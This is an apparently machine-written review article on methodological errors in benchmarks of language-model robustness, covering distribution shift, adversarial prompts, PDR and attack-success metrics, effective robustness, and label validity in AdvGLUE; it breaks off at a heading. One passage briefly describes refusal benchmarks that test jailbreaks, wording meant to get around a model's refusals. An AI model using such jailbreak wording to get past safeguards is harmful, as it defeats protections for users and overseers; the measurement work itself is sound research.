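# Methodological errors in benchmarks of language-model robustness to adversarial and out-of-distribution prompts

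## What robustness benchmarks for language models test and how they score it

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text how to continue or answer a prompt, the text it is given. A benchmark for such models consists of a set of test prompts and a rule for scoring the responses. Researchers have usually assumed that test prompts come from the same distribution as the training data. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* that this assumption often fails in real use. People misspell words, write in dialect, paste in contracts and tweets, and sometimes try to make a model misbehave. Robustness benchmarks measure how much of a model's good behaviour remains when prompts change in these ways.

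"Good behaviour" is a broad term here. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, include accuracy, factuality, safety and fairness in what a robust model maintains when its inputs vary. A model can therefore fail one robustness test by getting a sum wrong and another by helping to plan a burglary, and the two tests need different items and scoring.

### Distribution shift and adversarial prompts

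A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the data used to train or tune a model and the data used to test it. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines a shift in the inputs as P₀(X) ≠ P̃(X), where P₀(X) is the distribution of the training inputs and P̃(X) is that of the test inputs. The distribution of correct answers can also shift, for example when four in five training reviews are favourable but only half of the test reviews are. An out-of-distribution (OOD) prompt differs from the training data in source, style or population, in a way the tester can state.

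For a model tuned to classify modern film reviews as positive or negative, "The players are well chosen and the tale doth please" is an out-of-distribution (OOD) prompt because its style is centuries older than that of the reviews. *aiXamine* (2025) presents a suite of safety and security tests that includes 9,592 sentences of roughly this kind, adapted from SST-2, a standard collection of sentences labeled positive or negative. Some have single words swapped ("do" becomes "doth"), and others are paraphrased in a different style, which changes them more.

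An adversarial prompt is one that somebody altered or chose to make a model fail. Suppose a tester tries twenty misspellings of the instruction "Classify this review as positive or negative", finds that the model answers incorrectly when given "Clasify", and keeps that one. This prompt is adversarial because of how the tester found it. It need not be OOD, because the typo probably appears many times in the training data of a model trained on web text. The archaic review is OOD but not adversarial, because its author consulted no model while writing it. The model may well label it correctly.

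Li and colleagues use the terms differently, treating an altered text as a sample from a shifted distribution close to the original one, which makes every adversarial example OOD by definition. This is partly right, because a test set containing only prompts that fooled a model is a skewed sample, even if each prompt would pass unnoticed in the training data. But readers can then no longer tell from the label "OOD" where a text came from, and judging a benchmark is easier when they know both the text's source and whether anyone selected it for causing failures. A dataset can also combine an unfamiliar source with such selection. Yuan and colleagues' benchmark, BOSS, has fifteen OOD datasets, and in four of them people or programs had written or altered the items to fool a model. A low score on one of those four could come from the unfamiliar source, the selection, or both.

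Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, draw a more formal distinction that affects scoring. In their adversarial case, the tester adds an alteration δ to an input X, giving X′ = X + δ, and the correct answer stays the same, so Y′ = Y. In their OOD case, the new input has its own correct answer Y′, and they also accept a response in which the model declines to answer what it does not know. An adversarial item can therefore normally be compared with the base prompt it was made from, to see whether the model answered the same question worse. A tweet in an OOD test of a model tuned on product reviews usually has no base prompt, so testers can only compare whole datasets, which may differ in difficulty as well as in source.

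### Two families of benchmark

Benchmarks in the first family measure accuracy on ordinary tasks after the tester changes something about the input. Each item has a known right answer, and a wrong answer counts as a failure. Three examples differ in what the tester changes.

AdvGLUE changes the text that the model has to judge. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) draws on five tasks from GLUE, a widely used collection of English language tests: sentiment (SST-2), duplicate questions (QQP), and inference between sentences (MNLI, RTE and QNLI). Wang and colleagues altered items with typos, synonyms, restructured sentences and irrelevant additions, and included other items that people had written to be hard. In one QNLI item, the model must say whether a sentence answers a question about the population of the Dutch Republic, which it does not. Adding a meaningless web link to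 the question changed the prediction from "false" to "true" in all the models used to build the set, which were versions of BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models. Wang and colleagues kept an item with typos, synonyms or a restructured sentence only if it fooled all of these models and then passed a check by human annotators. They did not apply this filter to irrelevant additions or to the items that people had written. The test set has 4,978 items. ELECTRA, a strong model of the time, averaged 93.16 on GLUE and 41.69 on AdvGLUE.

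BOSS tests models on text from different sources, mostly without rewriting it. For each of five tasks (sentiment, toxicity detection, inference, finding names in text, and extracting answers from a passage), Yuan and colleagues chose one dataset as in-distribution and three as out-of-distribution (OOD). For sentiment, the in-distribution set contains Amazon reviews from 29 product categories, and the OOD sets contain tweets, sentences from film reviews, and a collection that annotators wrote partly to make existing models fail. A model tuned on the Amazon reviews fails an item when it mislabels a tweet.

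*PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) splits an input into [P, x], where P is the instruction ("classify this text as positive or negative") and x is the sample to which it applies. It alters P and leaves x unchanged. AdvGLUE alters x, so each alteration affects only one item. Because the same instruction is used for many samples, a single bad word in P can lower the score on a whole dataset.

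The second family of benchmarks, of which AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT are the best known, measures refusal. Each item is a request that a safety-tuned model should refuse, such as one for help with a crime, so there is no correct answer to match. The tester may send the request as it stands or use a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get around the refusal. A response counts as a failure if a judge (a person, a rule or another model) decides that it gives the harmful help. A model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would therefore get a perfect score.

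Zhu and colleagues make the same distinction. They wrote their altered prompts to imitate mistakes an ordinary user might make, and none is meant to elicit harmful output. "Adversarial" thus covers both a typo in a maths instruction and a deliberate attempt to extract dangerous advice, and robustness to one is weak evidence of robustness to the other.

### Clean score, performance drop rate and attack success rate

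The clean score is a model's score on the base prompts, before anyone alters them. Zhu and colleagues wanted to compare losses across tasks with different scales: accuracy for classification, F1 (a measure of overlap with a reference answer) for reading comprehension, and BLEU (overlap with a reference translation) for translation. A fall of ten points means different things on each of these, so they divide by the clean score and obtain the performance drop rate:

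PDR = 1 − (score on altered prompts / clean score)

A PDR of 0 means no loss in score, and a PDR of 1 means the score fell to zero. The PDR is negative when the altered prompts raise the score, which sometimes happens.

The attack success rate (ASR) counts items instead of comparing averages. Wang and colleagues count only the items that the model answered correctly at first:

ASR = (items right on the base prompt and wrong on the altered one) / (items right on the base prompt)

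The printed formula divides item by item, which is undefined for any item the model originally got wrong. It is most naturally read as the ratio of the two counts.

Suppose a model labels 160 of 200 film reviews correctly, a clean score of 80%. The tester then alters all 200 reviews. The model now mislabels 40 of the 160 it had right and correctly labels 10 of the 40 it had wrong, which leaves 130 correct answers, or 65%. The performance drop rate (PDR) is 1 − 65/80 = 0.1875, about 19%, and the attack success rate (ASR) is 40/160 = 25%. The PDR is lower because the 10 newly correct answers offset some of the 40 newly wrong ones, while the ASR counts only the newly wrong ones. The gap grows as more wrong answers become right.

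On refusal benchmarks, the denominator of the attack success rate (ASR) is normally the full list of requests, because there is no initial set of correct answers to use instead. The ASR also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets at each request. If one success in many tries counts, extra attempts can only raise it. A reported ASR of 30% is therefore incomplete without the denominator and the number of attempts.

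### PromptRobust in detail

Zhu and colleagues first released their benchmark as PromptBench, and surveys such as *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024) still use that name. It is a useful main example because its design is easy to follow and its paper is detailed enough to show where the numbers come from.

The benchmark uses four types of instruction, which either describe the task directly or give the model a role ("as a mathematics instructor"), with or without three worked examples. For every dataset, it keeps the three instructions of each type, out of ten tried, on which a model scored best. It then alters these at four levels, using seven methods adapted from earlier work. The examples below all start from "As a mathematics instructor, calculate the answer to the following problem". The last column gives each method's average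 PDR across models and datasets.

| Level | Change to the instruction | Example | Average PDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | Typos inside words | "iestructor", "answex" | 0.21 and 0.17 |
| Word | Synonyms or words that fit the context | "prof" for "instructor", "address" for "answer" | 0.31 and 0.33 |
| Sentence | Irrelevant text at the end | "and false is not true", or ten random characters | 0.12 and 0.11 |
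| Meaning | A new instruction, written in one of six other languages and translated into English | "Compute the result of" | 0.22 |

Part of the larger drop at word level may come from substitutions that change the prompt's meaning, such as "calculate the address" for "calculate the answer".

The instructions apply to thirteen datasets covering eight tasks: sentiment, grammatical correctness, duplicate sentences, inference, general knowledge (MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects), reading comprehension, translation and mathematics. Using the full datasets was impractical because the search for one adversarial prompt took about a hundred passes over a dataset on average. The benchmark therefore used samples of at most 1,000 items from each GLUE dataset, or 200 for ChatGPT and GPT-4. It also used up to ten questions per MMLU subject, 200 reading comprehension items, about 100 items per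 translation dataset and 160 mathematics items. The smallest set, an inference task called WNLI, has 71 items, so a single changed answer moves its score by 1.4 points.

Three instructions of each of four types, seven methods, thirteen datasets and five models make 5,460 combinations. The total is 4,788 adversarial prompts because 672 combinations were removed after Vicuna and Llama 2 produced meaningless output on four datasets. GPT-4 is not one of the five models because searching for prompts against it would have cost too much, so Zhu and colleagues gave it the prompts they had found against ChatGPT.

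That substitution matters for the 2023 results, which describe models now several generations old. GPT-4 and Flan-UL2, an open model from Google, scored as the most robust, each with an average PDR of 0.08. T5-large followed at 0.13, ChatGPT at 0.18, Llama 2 at 0.51 and Vicuna at 0.69. But the paper also reports that prompts made against one model usually do little harm to another, which made GPT-4's test easier than ChatGPT's, and it acknowledges that GPT-4's low PDR may reflect this.

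Vicuna's figure has a different problem. Its clean score on SST-2 was 21%, on a task with two possible labels where guessing would get about half right. A model that far below chance has most likely failed to answer in the expected form, rather than misjudged most of the reviews. Zhu and colleagues dropped three other models for poor clean scores, including Dolly, which scored 0.53% on duplicate questions, where T5-large scored 86.67%. Altering a prompt can also cause a model to answer in the wrong form. Zhu and colleagues describe a misspelt instruction to which the model replied "None of the above choices". The PDR combines errors like this with wrong labels.

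In a side experiment, GPT-4 averaged 81.48% on ordinary GLUE items with clean instructions and 66.91% on AdvGLUE's altered items. When the instructions were altered as well, one of the typo methods lowered the average only to 64.32%, while one of the synonym methods lowered it to 10.73%, with a score of zero on RTE, another task with two labels. It seems more likely that the synonyms broke the answer format or changed the task the instruction described than that they left GPT-4 unable to compare two sentences, but the published scores are not enough to settle this.

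Results also vary widely around the averages. The strongest word-level method has a mean PDR of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.34, so some prompts severely reduced performance and others had no effect. The paper's introduction gives the average word-level drop as 39%, but its results section gives 33%, which matches its results table.

### The decisions in an evaluation

Every number above depends on choices the testers made before or just after the models answered. These choices come in a rough order, and PromptRobust illustrates each.

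1. The tester chooses a shift and states it. Zhu and colleagues varied the wording of instructions and kept the samples fixed.
2. The tester selects the base prompts and makes the altered ones, which includes checking that each altered prompt still has the same right answer. Sample size enters here too, as with the 71 items of WNLI.
3. The test is either static, with its prompts fixed before anyone looks at the model under test, or adaptive, with prompts that the tester revises in response to that model. Five models in PromptRobust faced alterations that a search had fitted to them, and GPT-4 faced a finished list.
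4. The tester checks for leakage, the presence of test items or close variants in the training data. PromptRobust draws on public datasets, some of them years older than the models. Ni, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks*, reviewed 283 benchmarks and put scores inflated by such contamination among the main faults of current ones.
5. The tester fixes the prompt format: the wording, layout, answer labels and chat template in which each item reaches the model. Adding three worked examples cut the average PDR in PromptRobust from about 0.33 to 0.21.
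6. A judge decides what counts as a failure. For a sentiment label a string comparison will do, provided the model answers in the expected form. For a harmful request someone or something has to read the response.
7. The tester applies a counting rule, which settles the denominator, the number of attempts per item, and whether the published figure is an average over all altered prompts or the result on the worst one.

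## Choosing a distribution shift and a baseline

To call a test out-of-distribution (OOD), a tester has to compare it with the data a model learned from. A few years ago testers usually had access to that data. They tuned a pretrained model such as BERT on one labelled dataset and tested it on another, using the tuning set as the in-distribution reference. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) follows this approach, with 15 OOD test sets for models tuned on eight tasks from GLUE. Two of the datasets, MRPC and QQP, both involve judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, and each serves as an OOD test for models tuned on the other. A dataset is therefore OOD only relative to a particular training set, so the label means little unless the tester names that set.

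Outsiders usually cannot identify a large language model's training distribution, because developers train on a large share of the public web and seldom publish their sources. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which of the fifteen out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets in their BOSS benchmark are OOD for the large models they tested.

### Establishing that a test is OOD

The simplest approach is to assume that a dataset is out of distribution (OOD). Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested two sizes of Llama 2 and the open model Mixtral 8x7B on 300 product reviews from the online shop Flipkart and 100 medical diagnosis items from DDXPlus. They explicitly assume that both datasets are OOD for all three models. It is good that they say so, but the assumption is doubtful for Flipkart because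 product reviews are very common online. GLUE-X had already used Flipkart as an OOD set, but relative to sentences from film reviews. The dataset seems to have kept its OOD label even though the models changed. This affects the study's main result, the correlation between adversarial and OOD scores. If Flipkart reviews resemble the training data, part of that correlation is between adversarial scores and ordinary accuracy.

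*DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, rejects existing datasets because nobody can check them against the training data, and creates OOD items by rewriting. It starts from 872 of the film-review sentences in SST-2. Two of its ten versions change single words or spacing. The other eight paraphrase the whole sentence as a tweet or in the style of Shakespeare, the Bible or Romantic poetry, each at two strengths. The weaker paraphrase stays closer to the original meaning and the stronger one closer to the target style. Together with the originals this makes 872 × 11 = 9,592 sentences, the number in the set that *aiXamine* reuses for its OOD score. Some of the accuracies, in per cent:

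| Version of the sentences | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.65 | 94.38 |
| Shakespearean words swapped in | 83.26 | 92.66 |
| Tweet, weaker paraphrase | 82.00 | 90.37 |
| Shakespeare, weaker paraphrase | 80.05 | 89.11 |
| Shakespeare, stronger paraphrase | 64.56 | 83.14 |
| Bible, weaker paraphrase | 70.99 | 84.52 |

*DecodingTrust* treats biblical English as OOD, which is odd for a model trained on the web, where the Bible is presumably among the most copied texts. It argues that such styles have few sources and differ greatly from modern English, which makes them rare rather than absent. The most useful part of the design is the comparison with tweets, a style the models must have seen often. GPT-4 still lost 4 points on tweets, so some of the loss on every paraphrased version probably comes from the machine paraphrasing rather than the style. GPT-4's loss on the weaker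 Bible version is about 10 points when compared with the originals, but only about 6 when compared with tweets.

The two Shakespearean paraphrases raise a similar doubt. GPT-3.5 scored 15 points lower on the stronger one, perhaps because its style is more Shakespearean, or perhaps only because it garbles more of the reviews. Style seems to be at least part of the cause, because eight worked examples in the same Shakespearean style raised GPT-3.5's score on the stronger version from 64.56% to 74.20%, while eight in ordinary English raised it only to 67.70%.

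Yuan and colleagues conclude that the only shift testers can confirm for a large model is one in time, using text from after its training data ends. *DecodingTrust* includes such a test, with 855 multiple-choice news questions from 2020 and 263 from early 2023. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 77% to 20%, and GPT-3.5's from 73% to 44%. GPT-4's fell further because it declined to answer 73% of the 2023 questions, against 36% for GPT-3.5. When it did answer, it was right slightly more often than GPT-3.5. Declining is the better response when a model has no information about an event. A shift in time is easier to confirm than other shifts, but this test measures how a model handles missing facts, which is different from labelling a review in an unfamiliar style. The test also goes out of date, because the next model's training data may well include 2023.

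Testers can be more certain that test items are out of distribution if they control the training data or can inspect it. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a small model from scratch on simple GPT-4-generated stories, which should contain no typos, and then adds typos to the test items. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take both images and text, measures how far the images chosen by its rules overlap in meaning with the training data of open models. It estimates, at 95% confidence, that the overlap is at most 5% for at least 90% of such models. Neither method gives a direct measurement for a commercial model with private training data.

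Without that access, a tester can still state what the test items differ from. Others can check a description such as "SST-2 sentences rewritten in biblical style", unlike "OOD for GPT-4". This matters because a model can look robust when a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, and still fail when the goal or the form of interaction changes.

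### How BOSS and GLUE-X pair their datasets

Yuan and colleagues followed a published procedure to choose each in-distribution dataset in BOSS and the three OOD datasets paired with it. They first picked a large and varied dataset as the in-distribution reference. To measure how similar the candidate datasets were in content, they used a language model to turn each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compared the datasets' average vectors on a scale where 100 means identical. The film-review datasets SST and IMDb, which earlier studies often used as an in-distribution and OOD pair, score 84.62, so doing well on both is weak evidence that a model is robust to distribution shift.

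Low similarity to the training data is also not enough to make a dataset a hard test. IMDb's similarity score with the Amazon product reviews is only 36.67, yet T5-large, an older Google model, got 92.69% on IMDb after tuning on the Amazon reviews, compared with 90.94% on the Amazon test set. This may be partly because IMDb has two labels and the Amazon set has three. Yuan and colleagues therefore also ran the tuned model on every candidate dataset and gave priority to those on which it did worst. The model scored 75.16% on SST, 49.90% on a set of tweets and 47.38% on DynaSent, which annotators wrote partly to make models fail.

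Choosing datasets by the size of the drop makes the benchmark demanding, but a model may do badly on a dataset because the text is unfamiliar, the items are hard or the labels are poor, and this procedure selects for all three. Human scores help to separate these causes. For GLUE-X, Yang and colleagues gave annotators instructions and a few in-distribution examples, then asked them to label 1,000 items from each OOD set. The annotators' average fell from 87.10 to 80.14, while the best model, ELECTRA-large, fell from 89.18 to 74.62. People presumably do not need retraining to move from film reviews to shopping reviews, so about half of ELECTRA's drop may come from harder test sets, though the human figures for three of the eight tasks were still provisional.

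Both groups also asked whether the in-distribution score predicts the OOD score. Yuan and colleagues varied the size of the model, the length of training, the number of examples and the number of parameters they tuned, and plotted one score against the other. The pattern depended on the task:

- For sentiment, finding names and most toxicity tests, OOD scores rose in a straight line with in-distribution scores, but more slowly, so the gap widened as models improved.
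- For extracting answers from a passage, OOD scores rose slowly at first and then quickly once models did well in-distribution.
- For inference between sentences, OOD scores mostly fell and then rose. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models pick up shortcuts, such as counting shared words, before they learn the task. In the example they plot, however, the OOD scores run only from about 28% to 38%, on a task with three labels where guessing gives about 33%.
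- On one toxicity dataset, AdvCivil, whose items a program had altered to fool a model, better in-distribution scores went with worse OOD scores.

GLUE-X also gave mostly straight lines, with an inverse relation on MRPC. Testers who see a straight line on one pair of datasets should therefore not assume they will see one on the next.

### Test splits that stay in use by habit

Many published pairs never went through a procedure like the one for BOSS. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, collected train-test splits from 177 computational linguistics papers of 2020 to 2022. They kept 101 splits and tuned 19 models, ranging from 60 million to 13 billion parameters, on the training sets. On 14 of the OOD splits, at least one model scored above 90% in-distribution and lost no more than 3 points on the OOD set, a margin they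 allowed for random variation. In most of these cases, a small model met both conditions. The Amazon-to-IMDb result above would also meet them.

If an ordinary tuned model loses almost no performance on a split, a new training method has little room to improve on it. Researchers kept using such splits, presumably because earlier papers had used them and they wanted comparable results. Other old splits were still hard. Nearly all of those for claim verification and paraphrase identification caused larger losses, and no model met the two conditions on reading comprehension.

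These results do not carry over directly to the way people now use language models. All 19 models had been tuned on the split's own training set, which made the standard test set in-distribution for them. A prompted model has usually had no such tuning, so for it the standard test set is just another dataset. When Gupta and colleagues prompted Mistral-7B with a few examples instead of tuning it, it scored below 70% on the in-distribution inference sets. On some splits, its in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores were close together but both low, and a small gap of that kind is very weak evidence of robustness. Two high scores would not settle the matter for a current model either, because it may have been trained on both test sets.

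### What the drop is measured against

Low clean scores cause trouble more generally because the performance drop rate (PDR) ignores the accuracy expected from guessing. In a hypothetical test with two possible answers per question, guessing gets 50%. Model A falls from 90% to 72% when the prompts change, a PDR of 0.20. Model B falls from 60% to 51%, a PDR of 0.15, and so appears more robust. But A's margin above chance fell from 40 points to 22, a loss of 45%, while B's fell from 10 points to 1, a loss of 90%.

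If c is the score from guessing, the share of the margin that a model loses is:

1 − (altered score − c) / (clean score − c)

This measure is sensitive to small errors when a model scores close to chance. B's denominator is only 10 points, so a one-point error in its altered score changes the result by 10 percentage points. It is probably better not to publish a robustness figure for a model that close to chance.

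A model that always gives the same answer can also score differently on the two test sets. In the BOSS toxicity results, the open model T0-3B scored 10.60% on the in-distribution comments and 80.92% on AdvCivil. LLaMA-7B, with a few worked examples in its prompt, scored 89.70% and 20.17%. By PDR, LLaMA lost 78% of its score and T0-3B gained 663%. But the task has two labels, and the two models' scores add up to about 100 on each dataset. It looks as if each model gave nearly every comment a single label, the two models chose opposite labels, and the proportion of toxic comments differed between the datasets. If that is right, neither change measures robustness. A tester can catch this by reporting what a constant answer would score on each set.

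### Effective robustness

Even after correcting for chance, a stronger model will usually do better on an OOD set because it is better at the task. Effective robustness is the OOD accuracy a model has beyond what its in-distribution accuracy predicts. Taori and colleagues proposed the measure in 2020 for image classifiers. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) explains how to fit it and where it fails.

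The tester runs a group of baseline models, with a wide range of accuracies, on both test sets. Each accuracy x then goes through the logit transformation, logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On this scale the points often lie close to a straight line, and linear regression gives its slope w and intercept b. For a model with in-distribution accuracy x, the prediction and the effective robustness are:

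predicted OOD accuracy = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

effective robustness = actual OOD accuracy − predicted OOD accuracy

Here expit converts the result back into an accuracy. Suppose the fit gives w = 0.8 and b = −0.5. A model with 90% in-distribution accuracy is then predicted to score 77.9% OOD, so if it scores 82%, its effective robustness is 4.1 points. A model with 80% in-distribution accuracy is predicted to score 64.8%, so if it scores 70%, its effective robustness is 5.2 points. The second model has higher effective robustness even though it is less accurate on both test sets.

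A model's effective robustness depends on which models set the baseline and on the stage of training at which it is measured. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) fits its line to fully tuned models, which therefore have an effective robustness of about zero on average, and measures all others against them. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) found in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* that models pretrained on larger datasets have effective robustness partway through tuning but lose it by the end.

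An unsuitable reference set can reverse a robustness comparison. Shi and colleagues compared image models trained on ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned pictures. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the in-distribution test set, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when that test set was drawn from YFCC. In each case, the models that appeared more robust had not trained on the reference data, so they scored lower on it. This lowered their predicted OOD accuracy, which made their actual OOD accuracy look high by comparison.

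Shi and colleagues' remedy is to predict OOD accuracy from two in-distribution test sets at once, one for each source of training data. When they did this for 14 models trained on LAION, another captioned collection, average effective robustness fell from 5.96 points to zero. The method requires full knowledge of every model's training distribution, which they acknowledge rules out models with private training data.

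The same mistake is easy to make with language models. In BOSS, GPT-3.5 without examples scored 85.63% on Amazon reviews and 74.46% on DynaSent, while T5-large, fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, scored 90.94% and 47.38%. Measured against a line fitted to models fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, GPT-3.5 would probably appear to have very high effective robustness. That result would be misleading, because Amazon reviews are not GPT-3.5's training distribution in the sense that they are T5-large's, and DynaSent's adversarial items were written to fool older models.

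Leakage can raise or lower measured effective robustness, depending on which test set leaked. The model in the invented example scores 80% in-distribution and 70% OOD. If leaked OOD items raise the 70% to 75%, its effective robustness rises from 5.2 points to 10.2. If leaked in-distribution items raise the 80% to 90%, the predicted OOD accuracy becomes 77.9% and the effective robustness falls to −7.9. Shi and colleagues warn that their own OOD image sets may overlap with large pretraining collections. These calculations also assume that a line can predict OOD accuracy from in-distribution accuracy. A single straight line would be a poor baseline for the inference tests in BOSS, where OOD scores fell before they rose.

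### Whether robustness follows from task performance

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that models become robust once they master a task, and that researchers could spend less effort on measuring robustness. They ran nine open models on 100 items from each of six datasets, from film-review sentiment (IMDB) to graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Each item appeared in 24 configurations, which combined two paraphrases, two or four worked examples, three noise settings (such as tabs in place of spaces) and two sampling temperatures. A model counted as robust on an item only if it gave the same answer all 24 times. Across all pairs of model and dataset, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness.

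They anticipate the objection that an accurate model must be fairly consistent anyway. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would answer an item correctly in all 24 configurations about 48% of the time (0.97²⁴), whereas actual consistency on IMDB was 81% to 94%. This gap is weaker evidence of resistance to rewording than it looks, because errors are unlikely to scatter at random. A model that mislabels the same three difficult reviews out of 100 every time is 97% accurate and perfectly consistent without being especially resistant to rewording.

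Pooling the datasets creates a bigger problem. Average accuracy ranges from 97% on IMDB to 45% on GPQA, so much of the correlation probably arises because models are both accurate and consistent on easy datasets. Someone choosing between two models wants to compare them on the same dataset, where the paper's own results are less reassuring. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by one point in accuracy, but the larger was consistent on 78% of items and the smaller on 56%. On MMLU, a 6-point gap in accuracy came with a 40-point gap in consistency.

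A model can also be consistent because it is wrong every time, in which case changing the prompt can't lower its accuracy. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues draw on an existing benchmark of questions about tables, which measures robustness by how little each item's result varies. On its financial questions, Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of 0.04 but the highest robustness of 14 models, at 0.63.

The claim is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested light changes that preserve meaning, and they say their conclusions may not extend to strong adversarial attacks or to changes in meaning. They also did not measure accuracy on OOD data, and on AdvCivil in BOSS, accuracy and robustness moved in opposite directions. Their result does support the modest forecast that where current open models are nearly always right, they will mostly stay right when a user rephrases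 the question or adds stray characters. For comparing models, the fitted line is more useful as a baseline, as in effective robustness. The two gpt-oss models have almost the same predicted consistency on BoolQ, but a robustness test shows a 22-point difference between them that their accuracy scores do not predict.

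## Checking that altered prompts are valid test items

After choosing a shift, the tester alters the base prompts and scores the new answers against the old labels. This is fair only if the correct answers stay the same, and programs that alter text often change them. *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a film-review sentence that begins "I love the way that it took chances" and is labelled "positive". An attack program searching for a version that a model would get wrong replaced "love" with "hate" and made three smaller changes. The program takes its substitutes from a language model's predictions for a blanked-out word, and Wang and colleagues note that such a model does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms. A tested model that now answers "negative" has classified the sentence correctly, but its answer counts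 as a failure because the recorded label is still "positive".

A modest number of invalid items can account for a large share of the recorded failures. Suppose a program alters 1,000 reviews and reverses the true label of 100 of them, but the benchmark keeps the original labels. A model labels 90% of the altered reviews correctly, judged by their new text. It gets 90 of the 900 valid reviews wrong. It also gets 90 of the 100 invalid reviews right, but these are scored as failures because their labels are out of date. The reported accuracy is 82%, and half of the 180 recorded failures are errors in the test.

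In practice the invalid share can be far higher than one in ten. When Chen and colleagues hired people to check the output of three attack methods, the annotators accepted only 20.0% of the items altered with synonyms, 25.5% of those altered with words chosen to fit the context, and 31.5% of those altered with typos. The standard was strict, since an item could be rejected for changing a sentence's meaning even if its label was still correct. Not every rejected item would therefore cause a right answer to be marked wrong, but a score based on the unfiltered output would be a very poor measure of robustness.

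### How AdvGLUE filters its items

Wang and colleagues sent an AdvGLUE item with altered words to human annotators only if all three models used to build the set misclassified it and no more than 15% of its words had changed. Five crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk then labelled each remaining item, which stayed in the benchmark if at least four of them agreed and the majority label matched the original one. To qualify, workers had to label at least 85% of a batch of 20 unaltered items correctly. Between 33 and 70 of the 100 candidates for each task qualified.

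About 90% of the alterations that had fooled a model were rejected during checking. The table shows the percentage rejected at each stage, averaged over five methods of altering words.

| Task | Did not fool all three models | Too many words changed | Fewer than four workers agreed | Workers agreed on a different label | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 61.5 | 16.0 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 10.4 |
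| MNLI (inference) | 41.4 | 39.4 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| RTE (inference) | 56.0 | 21.4 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| QNLI (inference) | 63.6 | 18.6 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 50.7 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 5.0 |

Most of the discarded 90% of items were removed because they caused errors in one model but not in the others, which has no bearing on whether their labels were right. The human check removed only 10 to 14 percentage points of the total. This breakdown does not support the description in the paper's abstract, which says the discarded items changed the original meaning or misled human annotators as well.

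A better measure of the problem is the share of items annotators rejected among those they saw, which ranges from 53% on SST-2 to 71% on MNLI. These rates don't apply to altered prompts in general, because every item the annotators saw had already fooled three models, and a model that correctly reads an item with a reversed label is counted as fooled. Selecting items that models fail therefore also selects for bad labels, so benchmarks that do this have a greater need for human relabelling.

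Wang and colleagues also report Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several annotators:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. Across the five tasks, the qualified workers' kappas were between 0.60 and 0.74 on unaltered items and between 0.11 and 0.38 on altered ones. The alterations therefore seem to have made many items ambiguous to people as well as hard for models.

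After filtering, kappa rose to between 0.44 and 0.67. This is weaker evidence of quality than it looks, because the filter had removed the items on which annotators disagreed. The published human accuracy on the finished items, 85% to 92%, has the same weakness. It compares one randomly chosen annotator with the majority of the five, so if at least four of the five agree on every item, accuracy will average at least 80% regardless of the items' quality. An independent check would require new annotators.

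### What the filter misses

Some of the paper's own examples are doubtful. In one from QQP, the first question originally asked whether one can learn MMA (mixed martial arts) at 26, and the second asked the same about 24. The alteration changed the first question to "You can learn MMA at 24?" Both questions are now about the same age, but the label is still "not equivalent", so a model that answers "equivalent" is marked wrong. Perhaps the workers overlooked the number, or mistook the question for a statement because of its odd word order.

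Another QQP item changes "influenced" to "infected" in a question about who has influenced your life, but is still labeled as matching a question about the greatest influence on your life. Annotators presumably read "infected" as a slip, while a model that takes the word literally gets the item wrong. Agreement among annotators can't settle whether a robust model should guess what the writer meant, because that depends on what the benchmark is for.

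Wang and colleagues did not filter items with irrelevant additions or items written by people, because they considered these valid by definition or already checked by earlier projects. By their counts, the exempt items make up 35% of the test set. The exemption is reasonable for a meaningless web link at the end of a question, but it requires trusting that the other exempt items are valid.

The filter can also remove valid items. For 15% of unaltered MNLI items, the majority vote of the qualified workers differed from the official label. The filter must therefore have removed some altered items because their base prompts were hard or mislabeled. The remaining items are probably somewhat easier for people than the original dataset.

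### Automatic substitutes for human labels

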